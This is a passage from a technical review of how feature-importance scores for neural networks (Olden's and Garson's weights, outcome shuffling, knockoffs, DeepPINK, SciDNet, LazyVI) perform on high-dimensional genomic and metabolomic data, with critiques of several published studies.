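In all three cases, A has a marginal importance of 1 and a conditional importance of 0.36, while B has a marginal importance of 0.64 and a conditional importance of 0. A post-hoc score depends only on the data and a network trained on them, so it can't differ between mechanisms that produce the same data. Data from more patients would make the scores more precise, but they would still be the same in all three cases. So it isn't surprising that the scores did poorly at telling causes from indirect correlates in the causal-graph benchmark of Passemiers and colleagues.

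Separating the mechanisms requires an assumption or another kind of evidence. For example, MinShap's guarantee assumes that the outcome does not affect any feature, which rules out the third mechanism. Tumours often do change gene expression, so this assumption is doubtful for many expression studies. Sample weighting comes from methods for estimating causal effects, but those methods require the data to include every common cause of the feature and the outcome. Inherited DNA variants are an easier case because a tumour can't change which variants a person inherited. Even then, a harmless variant can predict disease almost as well as a nearby causal variant that is usually inherited with it.

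## Connection-weight rankings in genomic and metabolomic studies

Olden's score did well in simulations with a few inputs, but biologists have since applied it and Garson's score to data with thousands of inputs. In 2024, for example, *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* ranked RNA transcripts by their importance for blood pressure. Manzoori, Khaltabadi Farahani and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting SNP markers discriminating horse breeds by deep learning*, looked for DNA markers that distinguish horse breeds. In 2020, *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* scored metabolites in the urine of patients with gastric cancer.

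| | Blood pressure | Horse breeds | Gastric cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 5,842 transcripts, filtered from 19,644 | about 50,000 markers, split into blocks | 52 metabolites, filtered from 149 |
| Samples | 1,000 for training, 249 for testing | 795, plus 120 for validation | 83, a third of them for testing |
| Hidden units on the scored paths | 150, 50 and 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Predictive accuracy | modest, from separate classifiers | not reported for the networks | AUROC of 0.90 |
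| Networks behind each score | one | one | 100 |
| Null comparison for the scores | none | none | none |
| Validation of the ranking | known genes | breed assignment | agreement with a linear model |

The blood-pressure study used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs through a narrow layer and reconstructs them. A second branch predicted blood pressure and three measures of heart function from the narrow layer, and Olden's score combined the connection weights along the paths from each transcript through this branch. The training loss gave reconstruction a weight of 0.9 and prediction a weight of 0.1, so training mostly fitted the connection weights to reconstruction, a task unrelated to blood pressure.

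It is also unclear how well that branch predicted. The study instead trained separate classifiers on the 50 values in the narrow layer to sort people into low, average and high blood pressure. Their macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, was 0.46 for systolic and 0.47 for diastolic pressure, compared with 0.33 for a naive classifier. The classifiers also received each person's age, sex and body mass index, so their performance can't be attributed to the transcripts alone.

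The metabolomics study has more samples than features, but only about 55 of the 83 samples were in the training set, so the number of features was still close to the number of training samples. The study shuffled the diagnoses 100 times to test the network's accuracy, but didn't compute importance scores for the shuffled versions. Such a comparison is feasible even with many features. *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, compared the weights of 19,900 features with those from 1,000 retrainings on shuffled inputs.

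### Why the studies chose these scores

The blood-pressure study cites the 2004 simulation by Olden, Joy and Death as evidence that Olden's score is reliable. Manzoori and colleagues cite it too, but alongside one comparison that favoured Garson's algorithm for nonlinear relationships and another in which both scores did badly. They also note that all these comparisons used fewer than 20 inputs. The blood-pressure network had almost 300 times as many, so the simulation provides little evidence of how the score behaves there.

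The metabolomics study justifies Olden's score mainly with a mathematical argument. Partial least squares, a standard method in the field, compresses correlated measurements into a few weighted sums that track the outcome, and the result reduces to one coefficient per metabolite. Olden's score gives the equivalent coefficients for a network with linear activations. This argument is stronger than the simulation, but it holds only to the extent that the trained network is close to linear.

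Manzoori and colleagues divided their 50,000 markers into blocks and analysed each block separately because the full set overloaded the computer's memory. The size of a weight depends on the network it belongs to and on the other markers in the block, so a marker could rank higher because its block contained few strong predictors.

### Sixteen probes for known genes

The blood-pressure study checked its ranking against genes that earlier research had linked to blood pressure. Sixteen of the 5,842 probes (each probe measures one transcript) belonged to these genes. Three of the genes, *TPPP3*, *CRIP1* and *TIPARP*, were in the top 2% for systolic pressure, diastolic pressure or both. The mean absolute score of the 16 probes was in the top 15% for systolic pressure and the top 16% for diastolic.

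The study didn't compare these figures with random sets of probes, but the comparison can be roughly estimated. If the scores are independent and normally distributed around zero, the mean absolute score of 16 random probes will usually fall about 42% of the way down the ranking. Only about one random set in 10,000 would reach the top 15%, so the known genes probably rank higher than they would by chance.

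That is still weak evidence for the network. The known genes are in the literature because their expression tracks blood pressure, so sorting by simple correlation might rank them just as high. The filter also made it easier for them to rank high. It kept transcripts that were correlated with either blood-pressure measure at p < 0.05, or that were correlated with a measure of heart function and varied enough between people. Some of the transcripts ranked against the known genes were therefore included only because of a correlation with heart function. With five independent outcomes and no real associations, as many as 4,400 of the 19,644 transcripts could pass the filter by chance.

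A more demanding test would compare the known genes with random sets of 16 probes that have similar expression levels, variability and correlations with blood pressure. The network's ranking would contain information beyond those correlations only if the known genes scored higher than the random sets.

Even then, the test would provide little evidence about the unfamiliar genes, which are the reason for making the ranking. The top 2% contains about 117 probes, and finding three familiar genes among them doesn't show a laboratory which of the others to study. According to the blood-pressure paper, the study could not control the false discovery rate for transcripts, and a high score need not mean biological importance.

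Genes that earlier research links to a condition can also have little effect on a network's accuracy. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (2026) tested seven candidate genes from earlier work on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and found that removing any one of them had no robust effect on the network's accuracy. No gene appeared in the top 20 of all three rankings, which used attention weights, permutation importance and SHAP. A researcher could therefore have searched the literature for support for three quite different lists.

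### Pathways and well-connected genes

*engGNN* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on the expression of 22,372 genes in blood from 204 people with Alzheimer's disease and 530 without. The network classified 78.8% of test samples correctly, compared with about 72% for always guessing "no disease". Its importance score derives from Olden's. Each gene has its own hidden unit and also feeds into the units of related genes. A gene's score is the sum of the absolute first-layer weights on the links to and from it. *forgeNet* (2019) uses a similar sum.

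Among the 1,000 top-ranked genes, 354 had a pathway annotation, and 29 of these belonged to the calcium signalling pathway. A random draw from all annotated genes would contain about 10. Yang and colleagues note that many studies connect disrupted calcium signalling to Alzheimer's disease.

But a sum over links grows with the number of links. If every weight had the same typical size, a gene with 1,000 neighbours would score about ten times as high as one with 100, whatever the diagnoses were. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found the same kind of bias in P-NET. One of the two gene graphs came from a database of known interactions in brain tissue, where signalling genes may well have many neighbours. Random sets of genes with the same number of links would be a fairer comparison than all annotated genes. Retraining on shuffled diagnoses would show whether calcium signalling still ranked first.

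### Panels that identify a horse's breed

Manzoori and colleagues had a more practical goal, which was to find a small panel of markers that could identify a horse's breed. The markers didn't need to be causal, and a panel could be tested by using it to identify breeds. For each horse, they calculated how much more likely its markers were in its own breed than in another, and took the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A value above 1 means the markers were more than ten times as likely in the horse's own breed. The table gives the share of the 795 horses that passed this threshold. The third score is each marker's largest absolute first-layer weight in a network with two hidden layers.

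| Markers in the panel | Garson | Olden | Largest first-layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 6% | 44% |
| 100 | 32% | 34% | 78% |
| 200 | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| 350 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The simplest score did best with small panels, but the differences disappeared at 350 markers. However, Manzoori and colleagues tested the panels on the same horses they had used to choose the markers, and they did not include a panel of randomly chosen markers for comparison.

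A random panel might have done well too. Suppose the rarer version of every marker makes up 30% of copies in one breed and 20% in another. For a horse from the first breed, each marker adds on average

2·[0.3·log₁₀(0.3/0.2) + 0.7·log₁₀(0.7/0.8)] ≈ 0.024

to the logarithm. With 350 independent markers, the total averages 8.6 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so about 95% of horses would pass even a threshold of 4. On the real data, 94% passed that threshold with Olden's top 350 markers and 90% with Garson's. Separating 37 breeds is harder than separating two, and neighbouring markers carry overlapping information, so the calculation doesn't predict how a random panel would have done. It does show that high accuracy with hundreds of markers is no proof of a good ranking.

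The validation on 120 new horses from eight breeds can't show which method ranks markers best, because the number of available markers differed between methods. These horses came from another dataset, which included only some of the chosen markers. Of each method's top 460, it had 85 for the largest first-layer weight, 49 for Olden and 15 for Garson. The accuracies followed the same order, at 97.5%, 94% and 60%.

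### Agreement with partial least squares

The metabolomics study is the only one of the three that retrained its network to see how much the scores varied. It drew 100 bootstrap samples, trained a network on each, and called a metabolite significant if the 95% interval of its Olden score excluded zero. This improves on a single training, because the rankings of Claborne and colleagues changed a lot from one training to the next.

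Olden's scores correlated at 0.85 with the coefficients from partial least squares, and Garson's scores correlated at 0.75 with the corresponding unsigned measure. Twenty-five of the 52 metabolites were significant in the network and 23 in partial least squares, with 17 in common. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 11.

The study takes this similarity as a sign that both connection-weight scores are valid, but a narrower reading is safer. A network with two hidden units can behave almost like a linear model, and this one had nearly the same accuracy as partial least squares (AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89). If the two methods learned roughly the same function, Olden's score should resemble the linear coefficients. The agreement therefore suggests that the score was reasonably faithful to this small network. It is much weaker evidence that the metabolites matter in gastric cancer,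 because both methods learned from the same samples and could have picked up the same chance patterns.

Repeating the 100 retrainings with shuffled diagnoses would have been a useful check on the intervals. If they work as intended, only two or three of the 52 metabolites should pass by chance.

### Direct tests with more features than samples

Few simulations test connection-weight scores against known true features when features outnumber samples. The clearest example is in *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018), which used 1,000 simulated samples with between 50 and 3,000 features. One outcome was a weighted sum of 30 features plus noise, and the other was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 features, plus noise.

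Lu and colleagues fed all the features, plus a knockoff of each, into an ordinary network with two hidden layers. A knockoff is an artificial copy with no effect of its own. They scored the inputs by multiplying the weight matrices, which gives essentially Olden's score. They then selected features that scored sufficiently higher than their knockoffs, aiming for at most 20% of selections to be false. The table shows the share of true features selected, averaged over 20 simulations, for the ordinary network and for DeepPINK, their modified network.

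| Features | Ordinary network, sum | Ordinary network, cube | DeepPINK, sum | DeepPINK, cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 400 | 95% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 16% | 97% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 43% | 31% | 97% | 100% |

When there were at least as many features as samples, connection weights from the ordinary network missed at least half of the true features, even for the simple sum. DeepLIFT did about as badly on the sum, finding 46% of the true features when there were 3,000 features in total.

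DeepPINK found nearly all the true features, so the data contained enough information to identify them. It adds a layer in which each feature and its knockoff start with equal weights and compete during training. Its score is also a product of connection weights, so the formula can work when p exceeds n if the network's design suits it. Analysts can't apply this method to a network that is already trained, because the extra layer must be present when training begins.

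The rankings could have been good despite the low percentages. With a 20% target, the selection rule chooses either no features or at least five, so an ordinary network that ranked four true features far above everything else could still score 0%. This rule may partly explain the cube results at 200 and 400 features.

Later work hasn't filled the gap. *A graph-embedded deep feedforward network for disease outcome classification and feature selection* (Kong and Yu, 2018) simulated data with 5,000 features and 400 samples, but compared how accurately networks classified the samples, not how well they recovered the true features. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) scores each weight by the strongest L1 penalty at which the weight stays nonzero. Its method of making knockoffs needs at least twice as many samples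 as features, or at least 40,000 patients for 20,000 genes.

Yang and colleagues tested how well importance scores recovered the true features, using 5,000 samples and 250 to 1,000 features. In one setting with 1,000 features, an ordinary network classified 90.5% of test samples correctly, but its first-layer weights separated true features from irrelevant ones hardly better than chance (AUROC near 0.5). Random forests did no better. Networks given a known gene graph reached about 0.65, but Yang and colleagues had chosen most of the true features from the better-connected half of the graph and then added all their neighbours. A score that favours well-connected features would have an advantage on this test even if the network had learned nothing about the outcome.

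## Telling real importance from chance

Some feature always ranks first, even if none is related to the outcome. To judge whether a top gene's score is higher than expected by chance, an analyst needs to know what scores the same training method would give for the same patients if no feature were related to the outcome.

### Shuffling the outcome

Olden and Jackson's randomisation test of 2002 produces such scores by breaking the link between the features and the outcome:

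1. Train the network on the real data and compute every gene's score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients, but keep each patient's gene readings together.
3. Retrain the network in the same way and compute the scores again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.

The p-value for gene j is

p_j = (1 + number of shuffled runs in which gene j scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

For signed scores, the comparison uses absolute values. The procedure works with any score, not only connection weights. It also works when part of the starting weights remains after training, if every run starts from the same weights, because the remaining part is then the same in the real and shuffled runs.

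The null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of all the features together. If the hypothesis is instead that gene j is irrelevant while other genes matter, the p-values can be too small or too large.

The test can be too strict. Suppose a study has many more patients than genes, and one gene explains 90% of the variation in growth. A linear model trained on the real outcomes fits that gene's effect, which leaves only 10% of the variation to produce chance weights on irrelevant genes. Shuffling the outcomes breaks the gene's link to growth, so all of the variation can produce them. Chance weights are therefore about √10, or 3.2, times as large in the shuffled runs, and a second gene with a modest real effect may fail the test.

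It can also be too lenient. An irrelevant gene that is correlated with a driver gene can receive some of the driver's importance score in the real run, but shuffling removes both genes' relationship to the outcome. Early stopping may have a similar effect. If training ends when the held-out loss stops falling, a network trained on shuffled outcomes may stop almost at once, before its weights have grown. Irrelevant genes could then score higher in the real run because training lasted longer.

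Even so, comparing importance scores with those from shuffled labels is far better than making no comparison, but researchers often leave it out. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 networks with architectures based on biological knowledge and found only one whose developers had made it. In P-NET, the scores from shuffled labels were on a similar scale to those from the real labels.

### 400,000 retrainings or 999

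Testing 20,000 genes at the usual 5% level would produce about 1,000 false positives if none of them mattered. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, for a threshold of 0.0000025. But the smallest p-value that B shuffles can produce is 1/(B + 1), so at least 399,999 shuffles are needed for any gene to pass. Running them would take more than nine months if each shuffle required one minute of training.

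A faster approach is to record only the largest score in each shuffled run. A gene passes if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima. If the outcome is unrelated to every gene, the chance that any gene passes is at most 5%, as with the Bonferroni correction. Nineteen shuffles are enough in principle, because 1/20 = 0.05. Using 999 shuffles is more dependable and takes less than 17 hours.

The maximum scores from the shuffled runs are only useful as a threshold if the genes' chance scores are on the same scale. In P-NET, well-connected units score high even with shuffled labels, so they would set the threshold for every other unit. Dividing each unit's score by its typical score in the shuffled runs largely solves this problem.

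The threshold is still high enough to exclude some true effects. In the earlier linear example with 100 patients, 10,000 genes and five true effects, an irrelevant gene's weight has a typical size of 0.0022, and the 95% threshold for the maximum is about 4.6 times that, or 0.0102. A true gene's weight averages 0.01, so only about half of the true genes would pass.

### Climate variables and insect pests

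In *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology* (2006), Watts and Worner used a different comparison to check rankings from Olden and Jackson's method. They trained networks on 135 climate variables from 459 regions to predict whether each of four insect pests was present. For each species, they averaged each variable's contribution over 1,000 networks and selected the top-ranked variables that together made up 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the total contribution. They then trained new networks on each selection and others on the same number of randomly chosen variables.

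The selected variables gave significantly higher accuracy than randomly selected ones in all 36 comparisons, even with only four or five variables. The rankings therefore contained information about the data.

But this test evaluates sets of variables, and one or two strong variables could account for a whole set's accuracy. Watts and Worner also measured accuracy on the training data, because they wanted to see how the variables affected learning. A ranking fitted to chance patterns in these regions would also do well on that measure. The ecological study *Methodological issues in building, training, and testing artificial neural networks* found large differences between accuracy on training data and accuracy on independent data. Repeating the 36 comparisons on regions not used in the ranking would have been a stronger test.

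### Shuffling one feature and retraining

Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, shuffle one feature at a time instead of the outcome. Their score is the average squared slope:

T_j = (1/n) · Σ_i (∂f(x_i)/∂x_ij)²

One test compares the real score with scores from networks retrained after shuffling feature j. The other features keep their relationship with the outcome, so the test isn't too strict, as it would be if the outcome were shuffled. But shuffling feature j also destroys its correlations with the other features. The null hypothesis is therefore that feature j is independent of the outcome and all the other features, which Mandel and Barnett list as a key drawback.

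Suppose gene A drives growth and gene B is nearly identical to A. A network with weight decay gives each a weight of about 0.5, so T is 0.25 for gene B. After shuffling, gene B no longer helps predict growth, and its weight falls to almost zero. Gene B therefore passes the test easily, although it adds almost no information once A is known.

Each feature also needs its own set of retrainings. With the 500 shuffles per feature that Mandel and Barnett used, testing 20,000 genes would take 10 million retrainings, or 8 billion with enough shuffles for a Bonferroni correction.

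A companion test checks whether a feature's effect is nonlinear. In simulations with five independent features and 500 samples, it had a false-positive rate of 5% and detected squared and cubed effects every time.

### Knockoffs

A laboratory that can test 100 genes may accept some false leads if most of the genes it tests are relevant. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. At an FDR of 20%, a list of 100 genes contains about 20 irrelevant ones on average, though any particular list may contain more.

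Shuffled decoys, like those in the height study, give only a rough estimate of this share because they have no correlation with the real features. If gene B is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.8 with a driver, gene A, it will usually outscore its shuffled decoy. A knockoff of gene B would have the same correlation with gene A, so gene B could outscore its knockoff only by chance.

According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), Barber and Candès originally proposed knockoffs for linear models with at least as many samples as features. Lu and colleagues describe a later version that works with any model:

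1. Generate a knockoff for every feature without using the outcome. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Train a model on the features and knockoffs together.
3. Compute a score Z_j for each feature and Z̃_j for its knockoff.
4. Take a difference W_j that changes sign if the two trade places, such as |Z_j| − |Z̃_j|.
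5. Select the features for which W_j is at least some threshold t.

Here a feature is irrelevant if it tells us nothing more about the outcome once all the other features are known. For such a feature, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W_j ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have W_j ≥ t. The rule chooses the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

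where q is the target FDR. If 30 features have W_j ≥ t and five have W_j ≤ −t, the ratio is 6/30, which just meets a target of 0.2.

### At least 1/q features or none

The numerator in this rule is never below 1, so the rule must select either at least 1/q features or none. The minimum is five features at a target of 20%, ten at 10% and 20 at 5%. If only three genes matter, then even when a score ranks all three above the rest, the rule selects nothing at the 20% target unless two irrelevant genes are also selected by chance.

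Leaving out the 1 removes this minimum, but the rule then controls only a modified version of the FDR. When no feature matters, the difference with the largest absolute value is positive half the time, and the rule without the 1 then selects at least that feature. It therefore produces an entirely false list in at least half of such studies, whatever the target. With the 1 included and a target of 20%, this happens in about 3% of them.

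### DeepPINK's score is a product of weights

DeepPINK, the network by Lu and colleagues that recovered nearly all the planted features in their simulations, sends each feature and its knockoff through a pair of weights, z_j and z̃_j, before they enter an ordinary network. The scores are

Z_j = z_j · w_j and Z̃_j = z̃_j · w_j

Here w_j is the weight from pair j into the ordinary network, multiplied by entry j of the matrix product W1 · W2 · W3. That matrix product is Olden's score for the ordinary part of the network. The difference used for selection is

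W_j = Z_j² − Z̃_j² = w_j² · (z_j² − z̃_j²)

DeepPINK's score depends only on connection weights, so like Olden's, it ignores activation functions and biases. If the part of DeepPINK's network after the pairs were the example network, w_1 would be 0, so W_1 would also be 0 and DeepPINK would never select x1.

The error guarantee holds even if the score is not faithful to the network, because it requires only that an irrelevant feature and its knockoff have equal chances of getting the higher score. Ranking by simple correlation with the outcome would also meet this requirement. Leftover starting weights don't break the guarantee either, since they are as likely to raise the knockoff's score as the feature's. An unfaithful or noisy score only makes the method miss more of the true features.

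This helps to explain how DeepPINK can have a guarantee and still be of little use on some data. Passemiers and colleagues tested it in their 2024 benchmark and did not rate it among the best methods. On XOR, the path products for the true features can cancel, as in the earlier example. The benchmark ranked features instead of applying DeepPINK's selection rule. With a target of 20%, that rule can't make a fully correct selection when only two features matter.

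### When the feature distribution is unknown

The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features. With 20,000 genes, even a normal distribution has 200 million correlations to estimate, and data from 50 patients provide little information about them. If the estimate misses the correlation between gene B and gene A, the knockoff of gene B will lack that correlation too and be no better than a shuffled decoy, so gene B may pass. Ganguli and colleagues cite work showing that errors in the estimated distribution can increase the number of false discoveries, and report that strong correlations make this worse.

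Strong correlations also reduce power when the distribution is known. For standardised, normally distributed features, the correlation between a feature and its own knockoff is 1 − s. A common choice, which Liao and colleagues use, is

s = min(1, 2·λ_min)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, meaning the smallest variance of any weighted sum of the features whose squared weights add up to 1. For two genes with a correlation of ρ, λ_min is 1 − ρ. If ρ = 0.8, each gene has a correlation of 0.6 with its knockoff. If ρ = 0.99, the correlation is 0.98, so the knockoff is almost a copy and gets almost the same score. With fewer patients than genes, λ_min for the measured correlations is exactly 0, and this recipe simply duplicates every gene.

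An analyst with high-dimensional data therefore has to assume some structure in the correlations. Lu and colleagues estimated the inverse of the covariance matrix with a method designed for many features. Their simulated features really were normally distributed, and DeepPINK's false discovery rate was between 1% and 13% for a target of 20%. With the same kind of knockoffs, an ordinary network reached 29% in one setting and DeepLIFT reached 32% in another. Each figure is an average over only 20 simulations, so the two rates above 20% may be due to chance.

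Lu and colleagues also applied DeepPINK to data on 214 nutrients and 87 types of gut bacteria in 98 people, to find those associated with body-mass index. It selected eight nutrients and eight types of bacteria, and they found published support for all 16. At a true FDR of 20%, about three of the 16 would be irrelevant. If so, they found published support for the irrelevant ones too.

Knockoffs are random, so a second set can also lead to a different selection of features. One of the three methods by Liao and colleagues trains the network many times and decides by vote which features to keep.

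### Selecting clusters of correlated genes

Ganguli and colleagues' method, SciDNet, selects groups of correlated genes without using knockoffs. It first tests each gene's relationship with the outcome and keeps the genes with the strongest relationships. It then joins related genes into clusters, merges clusters that contain genes with a correlation of 0.9 or more, and picks the gene most strongly related to the outcome to represent each cluster. Finally, it trains LassoNet on many bootstrap samples and ranks the representatives by how strong the penalty must be to remove each one from the model.

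SciDNet estimates the number of false selections by counting how often a highly ranked representative's rank falls far from its average. Real effects should rank high in every bootstrap sample, while irrelevant genes should rank high only in some. A selected cluster counts as correct if it is a good proxy for at least one true feature.

SciDNet has no proven guarantee. Its main weakness is that bootstrap samples repeat many of the full dataset's chance patterns. The first step makes this worse because it selects the genes with the strongest associations in the same patients. The method could therefore underestimate the number of false selections.

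In simulations, however, the estimate worked well. With 400 samples, 1,000 features and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours, SciDNet kept its false discovery rate at or below the 15% target. It found between 71% and 98% of the five true features, depending on the noise and the type of effect. In one setting where it found 98%, DeepPINK found 7%.

That comparison disadvantages DeepPINK more than it appears to. At a target of 15%, the guaranteed knockoff rule must select at least seven features, so when only five are true, it can't select exactly the true ones. The comparison also counts a SciDNet cluster as correct even if it contains only a close correlate of a true feature.

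On real data, SciDNet's lists were short. For five cancer drugs tested on about 400 cell lines with 18,926 genes, it selected seven to ten clusters per drug, containing 12 to 25 genes. LassoNet alone selected 7,152 to 18,469 genes. On 71 samples of a vitamin-producing bacterium with 4,088 genes, SciDNet selected nine clusters with 160 genes in total, which would leave a laboratory with about 18 candidates per cluster, on average, to tell apart.

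### Tests on held-out patients

An analyst can also test conditional importance without knockoffs, by turning LOCO into a significance test. Let d_i be the increase in loss for held-out patient i when the network is trained without gene j. With m held-out patients, the test statistic is

z_j = mean(d) / (standard deviation of d / √m)

The null hypothesis is that the best prediction without gene j is as good as the best prediction with it. The test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level when z_j is above 1.64.

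LazyVI, the regression shortcut by Gao and colleagues, reduces the computation this test needs. But the proven limit on the shortcut's error shrinks only as fast as the test's standard error, in proportion to 1/√n, so the shortcut could distort z_j however many patients there are. In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes and proved that the error shrinks faster than 1/√n.

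Their proof requires the network to have far fewer weights than the square root of the number of samples. With 20,000 genes, even a network with one hidden unit has 20,000 weights, so the study would need far more than 400 million patients. The simulations by Singh and colleagues don't meet the condition either. They used 5,000 samples, whose square root is about 71, and a network with more than 3,000 weights.

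The theory also has a gap when gene j adds nothing. The best predictors with and without the gene are then the same function, so the variance in the proof's normal approximation is zero. Any differences between the two fitted networks come entirely from estimation error, but the proof relies on that error being negligible.

The test nevertheless performed well in the simulations. With ten independent features, it wrongly flagged the one irrelevant feature as important in 5.9% of cases for a linear outcome and 4.7% for a nonlinear one, close to the intended 5%. LazyVI detected each of the nine true features at least 96% of the time. For the nonlinear outcome, an existing held-out test called dnn-inference detected some of them less than 20% of the time.

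The LazyVI shortcut also came much closer to the retraining result than simple ablation did. Singh and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten eights from nines and measured the importance of the bottom half of the image. Retraining without that half raised the loss by 0.075, and LazyVI estimated an increase of 0.129. Replacing the pixels with their means, without adjusting the weights, gave an estimate of 1.05.

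| Method | What it limits | Features | Samples | True features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPINK | share of false selections, if the feature distribution is known | 50–3,000 | 1,000 | 95–100% |
| SciDNet | share of false clusters, without proof | 1,000 | 400 | 71–98% |
| LazyVI | false positives for each feature, if the network is small and n is large | 10 | 5,000 | 96–100% |
| dnn-inference | false positives for each feature, if n is large | 10 | 5,000 | 2–98% |

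Singh and colleagues also applied LazyVI to 15,837 genes from 521 people, some with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Each network had only five inputs (one gene, age, sex, education and the number of copies of a known risk variant), so the test measured what a gene adds to the other four inputs rather than to the other genes. Singh and colleagues ranked the genes by p-value and listed the top ten, none of which was in the top ten from logistic regression. Even if no gene mattered, the smallest of 15,837 valid p-values would typically be below 0.0001, so a place in the top ten is not in itself evidence that a gene matters.

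Held-out tests also need many patients when the effects are small. In the earlier example with 100 relevant genes, each with a weight of 0.1, removing one gene raises the expected squared error by 0.01, while the change for a single patient typically varies by 0.2. With a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 genes, z_j must exceed about 4.6. Even with perfectly trained networks, the test would need about 8,300 held-out patients to have an even chance of detecting a given relevant gene.
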